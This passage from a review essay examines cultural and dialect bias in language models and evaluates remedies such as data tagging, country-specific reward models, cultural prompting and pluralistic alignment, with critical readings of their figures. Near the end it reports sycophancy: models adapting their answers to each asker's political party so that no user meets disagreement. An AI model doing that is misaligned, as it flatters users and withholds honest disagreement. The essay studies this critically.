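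GPT-3.5 mostly answered in standard English. Its replies to messages in American English had 78 percent as many distinctively American features as the messages did. The equivalent figure was 72 percent for British English, 16 percent for Indian English and 2 percent for Jamaican English. Among the eight less prestigious varieties, the replies kept more features of those with more potential speakers. The researchers suggest that the amount of training data may explain this, but they had no figures for how much there was in each variety. Filters that drop dialect text could also contribute.

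A reply in standard English isn't necessarily a bad one, so native speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British messages, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties scored, on average:

- 25 percent higher for demeaning content;
- 19 percent higher for stereotyping;
- 15 percent higher for condescension;
- 9 percent lower for comprehension.

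Ratings for warmth were similar for most varieties, with Irish English highest and Indian English lowest. Speakers of every variety except African American English saw more stereotyping. Ratings for respect were 10 percent higher for the eight varieties, which is surprising given the condescension. The researchers suggest that some readers may find standard English more respectful.

These gaps may not come from dialect alone. The Indian and Nigerian messages were personal letters, while the American and British ones were Reddit posts. A different group of people also rated each variety, and a Kenyan and an American may use a five-point scale differently. A stronger test would be to write one message in both Jamaican and standard English and have people who speak both rate the two replies.

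Telling the model to imitate the user's style didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5's imitations scored 9 percent higher for stereotyping than its ordinary replies and 6 percent lower for comprehension. GPT-4's imitations were better than GPT-3.5's on comprehension and warmth but scored another 18 percent higher for stereotyping. The study didn't test GPT-4's ordinary replies. Reactions varied widely. One Jamaican speaker was impressed that ChatGPT understood so much, while a Singaporean called one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

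*Finding A Voice* (2025) describes a similar reaction to imitation. African American evaluators generally gave text chatbots good ratings for comprehension, warmth and trustworthiness, but lower ones when the chatbots used more features of African American English. The imitations may have been poor, or people may not want a machine to talk that way even if it does it well. One of Fleisig's African American raters was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea itself.

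Other recent work tests the models' attitudes instead of the speakers' reactions. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made decisions that disadvantaged them. Calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model a sentence in dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) describes earlier research in which models chose more negative adjectives for a speaker when the same message was in African American English than when it was in standard American English. Models may also not keep to the variety of English a user requests. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT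 often slipped back into American usage when a user had asked for British. These findings make it plausible that dialect speakers would still have complaints about current models, but they don't measure how condescending speakers find the replies.

### An American email for a Japanese boss

Readers may also receive messages translated by a model. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), American employees wrote five emails from a subordinate to a supervisor, including a request for more time, a refusal and an apology. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese using three prompts. The first asked only for a translation. The second stated that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitably polite tone. The third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette.

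Fifty native Japanese speakers then read all 15 translations, without knowing the English originals, and rated how appropriate the politeness, directness and formality were. They also rated how willing they would be to do what the email asked.

| Prompt | Appropriateness (out of 7) | Willingness to comply (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Reader described | 5.72 | 5.55 |
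| Etiquette explained | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts significantly improved appropriateness, but the difference between them was not significant. For willingness to comply, only the prompt that explained etiquette was significantly better than the plain one. The standard deviations for appropriateness (0.83, 0.91 and 0.84) don't support Tenzer and colleagues' claim that readers' judgements became more uniform with better prompts.

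The plain translations kept the supervisor's first name and added a Japanese honorific. The second prompt produced surnames, and the third added job titles. The emails did not become consistently less direct. The paper combines the readers' ratings for politeness, directness and formality into one score, so it is unclear which of these ratings improved.

Readers found even the plain translations fairly appropriate. The translations' remaining faults may not come from skewed training data, because a translator who is told nothing about the recipient could reasonably keep the first names an American used. The study had no emails by Japanese employees for comparison, so it can't show how far 5.83 falls short of the score a local colleague's emails would have received. It also used only five emails and measured only what people said they would do.

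### What writers and readers gain

With a language model's help, an American who knows no Japanese can apparently send a Japanese supervisor an acceptable email, and for many people that will matter more than a slightly foreign tone. The Indian participants finished their writing tasks in about two thirds of the time they took without AI. Nearly all the Japanese participants chose to see a draft when it was optional. Readers may also like the result, since people preferred GPT-4o's story morals to those written by other people.

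A move away from a writer's usual style is also not always a loss. Someone in Pune who describes Diwali to foreigners may want to leave out details that need explaining, and an apology might help an American whose emails sound curt. The Indian–American study did not measure whether the writers were happy with their essays or how readers responded to them, so it can't settle whether the time saved was worth the loss of detail.

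A choice that is good for each writer may still be bad for writers as a group. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a formal model in which shared assistance can make individuals easier to understand while reducing variety across the population. An applicant who adopts the standard email gets the whole benefit of sounding familiar to a foreign employer. The loss, one fewer email in a local style, is shared among so many people that no single writer has much reason to avoid it.

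### Could flattened writing train the next model?

Agarwal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. A model trained mostly on Western text suggests Western phrasing, people accept it and publish the result, and developers train the next model on that text, making it even more Western. Their experiment showed only that people accept the suggestions. The rest of the loop is inference, although separate evidence supports some of the other steps.

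AI-written pages make up a growing share of the web, and experiments have shown that models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose rare forms. Part of the reason is chance. If a regional expression occurs once in 10,000 sentences, a random sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on such a sample can't pass the expression on. But fresh human text can restore it, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) cites work in which repeated training stayed stable or adding real data prevented the decline. The outcome also depends on which texts people publish and which ones search engines and filters favour.

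Evidence that public writing has already become more uniform is weaker than it looks. Liu and Shu examined 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. By one common measure, answers on two of the technical sites abruptly became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. But similarity rose just as much when the researchers replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length. The answers had become longer, and once the researchers accounted for that, they found no homogenization on the technical sites. This doesn't rule out a loss of cultural detail, which an overall similarity score could easily miss.

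No one seems to have studied the whole loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls it unstudied, and *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the minority Chinese language Hakka, treats the effect on how communities speak and write as an open question. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that a separate test is needed to find out whether models also steer people towards the same few interpretations of what they read.

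A small invented model shows why it matters so much whether people's own habits change. Let *p₀* be the share of sentences in which unaided writers use some regional form, *a* the share of new text that people write with AI, and *r* how often the AI uses the form relative to its training data. If each model learns from the text of the previous round, the form's share in the next round is

$$p_{t+1}=(1-a)\,p_0+a\,r\,p_t.$$

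With *p₀* at 10 percent, *a* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8, the share falls to about 8.3 percent and stays there, because unaided writers keep supplying the form. If unaided writers instead gradually pick up habits from what they read, so that *pₜ* replaces *p₀*, the share shrinks by a tenth every round and is down to 3.5 percent after ten rounds.

In the second case, developers could remove every AI-written page from the corpus and still find less of the regional form, because people would have stopped using it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* makes the same point about cleaning training data. The two writing experiments can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they measured what people wrote with the assistant available, not how they wrote afterwards. Sakai and colleagues propose tracking people's unaided writing before, during and after a period of using such a tool.

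## What makes a model's answers fit more of its readers?

Researchers have tried to make models suit more readers by changing their training data, the answers they are trained to prefer and the instructions they are given. Most of their tests score answers against surveys, quizzes or another model's judgement, which is better evidence that the answers changed than that readers liked them more.

### Labelling the culture in the data

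Few of Olmo 3's example prompts are cultural, so one remedy is to train a model further on those that are. Sahu and colleagues tried this with Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci Instruct into 66 languages, then used their tags to select the cultural items, about 15 percent of the total.

The extra training hardly helped. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, and fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge. It also fell by 5 points on mathematics problems. Part of the reason may be that translated English prompts add few new places or customs.

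The team's second method keeps all the data and labels it. They added tags to the end of each prompt and the start of each answer to show the item's language, subject, task, location and kind of cultural content. They removed the prompt's tags from half the items, and dropped about half the tags at random within each item, so that the model would also learn to answer without them. The table compares two models that started from the same pretrained version of Tiny Aya, with Tiny Aya Global for reference.

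| Test | Trained without tags (%) | Trained with tags (%) | Tiny Aya Global (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 65.4 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 41.3 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| General knowledge (GlobalMMLU-Lite) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 53.5 |

Tags helped with norms and stereotypes but not with cultural knowledge. They may help a model use what it has learned, but they can't supply facts that the data lacks. On stereotypes, the tagged model still scored about 20 points below Tiny Aya Global, which had a larger and better-tuned mix of training data. The experiment can't show that the cultural tags caused the gains, because the model received the tags for subject, task, language and location at the same time. Training another model with everything except the cultural tags would show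 whether they did.

### Choosing text by its style

Tagging millions of items takes a large model and a lot of computing. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs less computing. They took 9 to 13 tuning datasets in each of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese and measured properties that a simple program can calculate, such as how varied the vocabulary is and how similar the items are in meaning. They combined these measurements into three scores per dataset, tuned three small models on each dataset separately, and tested the tuned models on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

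Some of the correlations are strong, such as the 0.85 between the first score and accuracy on one knowledge test among Llama models tuned on Arabic data. But the best predictor changed with the language, the model and the test. There were also more than a hundred correlations for Arabic alone, each based on only nine datasets, so a few strong ones would turn up by chance.

The researchers then selected items from the high or low end of each score and compared them with random samples of the same size. In Japanese, items with a high first score beat the random sample in 8 of 15 comparisons and lost in only one. In Arabic, the third score looked best, with 9 wins and 2 losses for high-scoring items. But low-scoring Arabic items had 8 wins and 3 losses, which is hard to explain if the score measures something useful. Across all 270 comparisons in the paper, the selected items had 85 wins, 62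 losses and 123 ties, a small advantage over choosing at random. Masoud and colleagues recommend checking each score against random samples for the language and model being used, which takes some of the computing the method was meant to save.

### Learning from native speakers' preferences

Guo and colleagues used preference tuning on four small models, drawing on ratings they already had from native speakers of answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. For each question, they paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and trained the models on the pairs. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to new questions from 1 to 10. Its scores closely matched native speakers' ratings (a correlation of 0.93).

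| Model | Chinese: before → after | Arabic: before → after | Japanese: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 → 7.6 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

Tuning on these preferences usually helped more than tuning on general-purpose preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large. Guo and colleagues conclude that such tuning strengthens models that already know a culture but does little for weak ones. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and gained 29 percent, more than any other model.

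The Japanese results better support the idea that knowledge has to come first. A version of the same Llama model with extra pretraining and tuning on Japanese text scored 5.7, while the original scored 2.6. Adding the native speakers' preferences raised the score to 6.0, slightly above an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So the additional Japanese text raised the score about ten times as much as the preferences did.

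Collecting such preferences also means deciding whose preferences to include. Two Arabic speakers rated most of the Arabic answers, and a third checked a sample. They may agree about wedding customs in their own countries and still misjudge what a reader in Morocco or Iraq would find appropriate.

### A reward model for each country

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. A developer could use the Chilean model, for example, to tune a chatbot for Chileans. The preference data for training came from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated several models' answers to their own messages.

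Their method starts from a general reward model. If a Chilean participant and the general model prefer the same answer, that pair says little about Chile in particular, so the method drops it. Each remaining pair gets a weight:

$$W=\min\left(e^{(r_+-r_-)/\beta},\,1\right)$$

Here *r₊* is the general model's score for the answer the participant preferred, *r₋* is its score for the answer they rejected, and *β* controls how quickly the weight falls. If *β* is 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 when the general model scores the rejected answer one point higher than the preferred one, and 0.05 when the gap is three points.

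The reasoning is that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. That is sensible for careless ratings, but the formula treats sincere ratings the same way. If the general model strongly favours secular consolation, a Chilean who always prefers a religious reply would have very little influence on the Chilean reward model, even though such a preference might be a reason to have a Chilean model.

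The gains were modest. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a participant preferred, averaged over the seven countries; random guessing would be right half the time.

| Starting model | No country data (%) | Ordinary tuning on country data (%) | Best version of the new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (small) | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.0 |

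For the newer Tülu model, even the best use of country data raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Where participants disagreed with the small general model, the best tuned version matched the participants' choices only 29 percent of the time. Training on the disagreements alone, without weights, raised this figure to 63 percent, but overall accuracy fell below 50 percent. Oh and colleagues caution that a higher figure isn't necessarily better, because a model that adopts every unusual preference could become badly skewed.

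The method did much better on a survey of national opinions, where the average match with people's answers rose from 83 to 90 percent. However, the researchers report this only for four countries where the method had already done well.

The country scores may also reflect individuals more than countries. The researchers included countries with as few as 21 participants and held back 15 percent of people for testing, so a country with 25 participants would have about four people in its test set. All the data is also in English, which makes it a poor guide to what Mexicans want in Spanish. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that others could use the same technique to tailor persuasion or misinformation to a region.

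### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting takes far less work, since it needs only one sentence and no training. Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that it moved OpenAI's models closer to many countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models. They put "You are a citizen of X" before each of ten survey questions, placed the answers on the map and measured the straight-line distance to the country's position. Cultural prompting had a consistent effect on these models as well.

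They also had a program rewrite the prompt to reduce that distance. The rewritten prompts beat the simple sentence in most settings. But the program optimized for ten survey questions, and a prompt that produces a convincing Egyptian answer about national pride may not help with a request to draft a letter. Eren and colleagues say such practical tasks still need testing.

Luther and Brown give a clearer idea of how much of the gap prompting closes. They told eight models which of six countries to answer for and added up the distances from each country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. Seven of the eight models moved closer overall. DeepSeek V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792 points, a drop of 24 percent. (The paper gives 31 percent because it divides by the smaller total. Its figure of 16.7 percent for GPT-5 may be too high for the same reason.)

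| Country named in the prompt | Change in distance, all eight models (%) |
|---|---|
| India | −22 |
| Japan | −19 |
| China | −17 |
| United States | −13 |
| Iran | +4 |
| France | +14 |

Even for India, more than three quarters of the distance remained. For France, the instruction backfired, and all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. Luther and Brown attribute this to the United States dominating what models learn about the West. The models may clearly represent how France differs from India, but not how it differs from the United States.

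When the prompt named a country, Llama 3.1's answers moved further from that country's in five cases out of six. Without that prompt, its answers were already fairly close to those of Iran, India and France, so exaggeration could improve the match less and worsen it more.

Guo and colleagues found the same unevenness outside surveys. Asking a model to play a role raised Qwen's score on Chinese questions from 7.3 to 7.9, more than preference tuning did, but lowered Gemma's score on Arabic questions from 5.3 to 4.1. A developer who adds a cultural prompt without testing it in each language could easily make the answers worse.

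*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that every method for steering a model towards a group should be judged by whether the model's answers represent that group, not just by whether they changed.

### Working out where the reader is from

People often give clues to their nationality in conversation, though most don't begin by stating it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use these clues. They wrote nearly 5,000 English conversations containing clues to one of ten countries, such as a local phone number or a purchase from the French shop Fnac. Each conversation came with an image and ended with a question about it, such as what temperature it showed. The reply to that question should use Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American.

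When asked directly where the user was from, the models were right about 80 percent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. They were much worse at choosing the right unit. Most could identify the user as French and could name the units the French use, but didn't combine these facts when answering. People who played the chatbot's part chose the right unit more than 85 percent of the time, so the clues were clear enough.

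The researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, and the larger models' choice of units became about as accurate as their guesses about the user's country. Smaller models also improved, but the gap between the two accuracies remained wider. For units at least, much of the problem lies in how models use their knowledge, so more training data would not be the only way to fix it.

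With no clues, the models most often did not name a country. When they did, it was usually the United States, yet they mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans rarely use, and prices in dollars. The dollar default may well come from the training data, since a search of web text found 113 million mentions of "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in the study combined. Training data explains the choice of units for speed less well, because imperial units were more common than metric ones in the same text.

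Units have a right answer, but many differences between cultures don't. At 6 PM, some people would say it is still afternoon and others would call it evening. For questions like this, Miao and colleagues measured only how often a model's answer changed when they changed the country in the clues:

$$D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}P(y_i\neq y_j)$$

*N* is the number of countries, and *yᵢ* and *yⱼ* are the model's answers for two of them. The sum covers every pair of countries. Ten countries make 45 pairs. If the model's answer is "evening" for seven of them and "afternoon" for three, its answers differ in 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, and the score is 21/45, or 0.47.

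Scores generally rose as conversations included more clues, and rose further when the models reasoned about the user first. This shows that the models adjusted their answers to culture, but not that the adjustments were accurate. A model that said "afternoon" for Brazil and "evening" for Japan would get the same score as one that did the reverse, and the researchers didn't ask Brazilians or Japanese which they would say. A model that exaggerated national differences would score higher than one that judged them correctly.

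A model that acts on every clue can also misjudge its reader. An American student in Lyon may shop at Fnac and still think in Fahrenheit. Miao and colleagues chose units because they are relatively safe to adapt, and warn that heavier personalization could reinforce stereotypes or overlook people with two cultures.

In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model should favour local items if the text points to a culture and stay neutral if it doesn't. They train a model on pairs of sentences with the same two possible endings. For example, "A representative Korean dessert drink" and "Alone at home, drinking" can each end with sikhye or espresso. For the first sentence, the model learns to rank sikhye above espresso. For the second, it receives a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the two drinks' scores.

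On *Camellia* and an earlier Arabic test, the share of pairs in which models wrongly favoured the Western item fell from 43 to 24 percent on average. Where the sentence pointed to no culture, models favoured the Western item 50.2 percent of the time, almost exactly even. An older method for removing bias did badly by this standard, because it made a Llama model favour Korean items as strongly in sentences that had nothing to do with Korea as in sentences about Korea.

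An even split may not be the right target, because the neutral sentences in these tests are in languages such as Korean and Hindi. Someone who writes in Korean about having a drink at home has already given a clue about their culture. The rule still has a clear advantage over cultural prompting, since it doesn't make a model mention Korea in every reply to a Korean user.

### Can a model stand in for a reader from another country?

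If models could imitate readers in other countries, developers could test a reply on simulated Indian or Brazilian readers before releasing it. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) ran an experiment that seems relevant in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*. They used 5,250 short accounts of emotional events, written by students in 15 countries in the 1990s and translated into English. Six models each played a person from each of the 15 countries in turn and chose which of seven emotions each account described.

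GPT-4o's average accuracy varied little with the country of the person it played, ranging from 72 to 75 percent across the 15 roles. It varied much more with the writer's country, from 62 percent for accounts from China to 80 percent for those from Austria and Malawi. Matching the role's country to the writer's didn't help overall. The paper's figures give an average of 74 percent for matched pairs, the same as for all pairs. China was a partial exception, since GPT-4o scored 67 percent on Chinese accounts when it played a Chinese person.

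One interpretation is that models don't change their reading much when assigned a nationality. But the experiment can't show how well they imitate foreign readers, because it didn't include any. It counted an answer as correct if it matched the emotion the writer had reported. If a real reader in India misunderstood an Austrian's account, a model that imitated that reader perfectly would be marked wrong. The models were also asked what a person of the assigned nationality would feel during the event, not how that person would interpret someone else's story.

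The difficulty with Chinese accounts may come from the translation or from how the students understood the task, among other possible reasons. The models often confused shame with guilt, and they gave more "shame" answers when playing Chinese people. Turdubaeva and Lee note that this matches psychological research on collectivist societies, but it could equally be a stereotype that the models learned from writing about such research. Asking Chinese, Indian and Austrian readers to judge the same accounts would help settle the question, and simulated readers can't replace real ones until someone does this.

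### One answer, several answers or a fitted answer?

These remedies serve different goals, and moving a model closer to one can move it away from another. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to reflect differing values, and much of the later work uses their terms. A model can present the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of views a society finds acceptable). It can adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism). Or it can give each view in proportion to how common it is in a population (distributional pluralism). Developers can also aim for a single answer that most people accept.

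The case for a single answer is strongest where people need to share facts. If ChatGPT describes China's political system differently in English and in Chinese, speakers of the two languages have less common ground when they argue about it. A shared answer is also easier for outsiders to check, and it doesn't require guessing who is asking. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* defends a version of this goal for political questions, where its standard is approval from people on opposing sides. There is also a moral argument for some common standard. Eren and colleagues cite earlier research in which models less aligned with Western populations were more likely to produce text that conflicted with human-rights principles.

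Its opponents object that "acceptable to most" tends to mean acceptable to the people whose preferences developers collected. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns that training on pooled preferences may build in one consensus set of values. In the simulation with PRISM's data, for example, non-white people did worse when white Americans chose the model for everyone.

Supporters of presenting several views can answer that nobody has to be left out and readers can choose for themselves. This approach also suits current methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that longer chatbot answers usually include a few perspectives anyway. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to do this deliberately, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different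 communities and another to combine their answers.

When a model lists several views, someone has to decide which ones are reasonable enough to include. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises this problem and adds that lists separate views from the social roles and relationships that give rise to them. Reading that "some people find comfort in prayer" is different from being comforted by a fellow believer. A list can help someone decide how to vote, but a person whose mother has just died may not want a survey of approaches to grief.

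Matching a population's views has a similar limit. If 70 percent of people in a country want religious consolation, a model that offers it in 70 percent of replies represents the country accurately, but chance decides whether each mourner gets the kind of reply they want. Matching makes more sense for simulating a survey, or for producing a varied set of answers for raters to choose from, as negatively correlated sampling does.

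Oh and colleagues want to fit answers to readers with country-specific models, while Turdubaeva and Lee suggest using signals such as the reader's location, native language and writing style. Their best argument is that good doctors and teachers already adapt explanations to their listeners, and nobody calls that bias. A reply that ignores the reader's culture still reflects a culture, usually that of whoever dominates the training data.

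The main practical difficulty with tailoring replies to nationality is accuracy. Suppose again that 70 percent of a country's people want a religious reply. A chatbot that gives everyone there a religious reply will suit that 70 percent but not the other 30 percent. A shared reply that 80 percent find acceptable would do better. In the studies of offence and preference, individuals differ much more than countries do, so nationality will often be too weak a clue for questions of value.

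Better guesses about the individual would solve that problem but worsen sycophancy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model can cover many views across all its users while giving in to each user's own. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment behaved rather like this when they adapted to the asker's party. Together, their answers represented both parties, but neither a Democrat nor a Republican would have met much disagreement. The paper therefore proposes also testing whether disagreement stays visible when a user pushes back.

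The three positions conflict less if the goal can depend on the question. An emergency number should match the caller's location, whatever their culture. An account of how a government treats its critics should be the same in substance for every reader, although the wording and background can vary. Consolation seems best when it is fitted to the reader, but the chatbot could ask what kind of comfort they would find helpful instead of inferring their faith from their language or where they shop. Asking would add one more message, and none of the experiments above tested a chatbot that does it.
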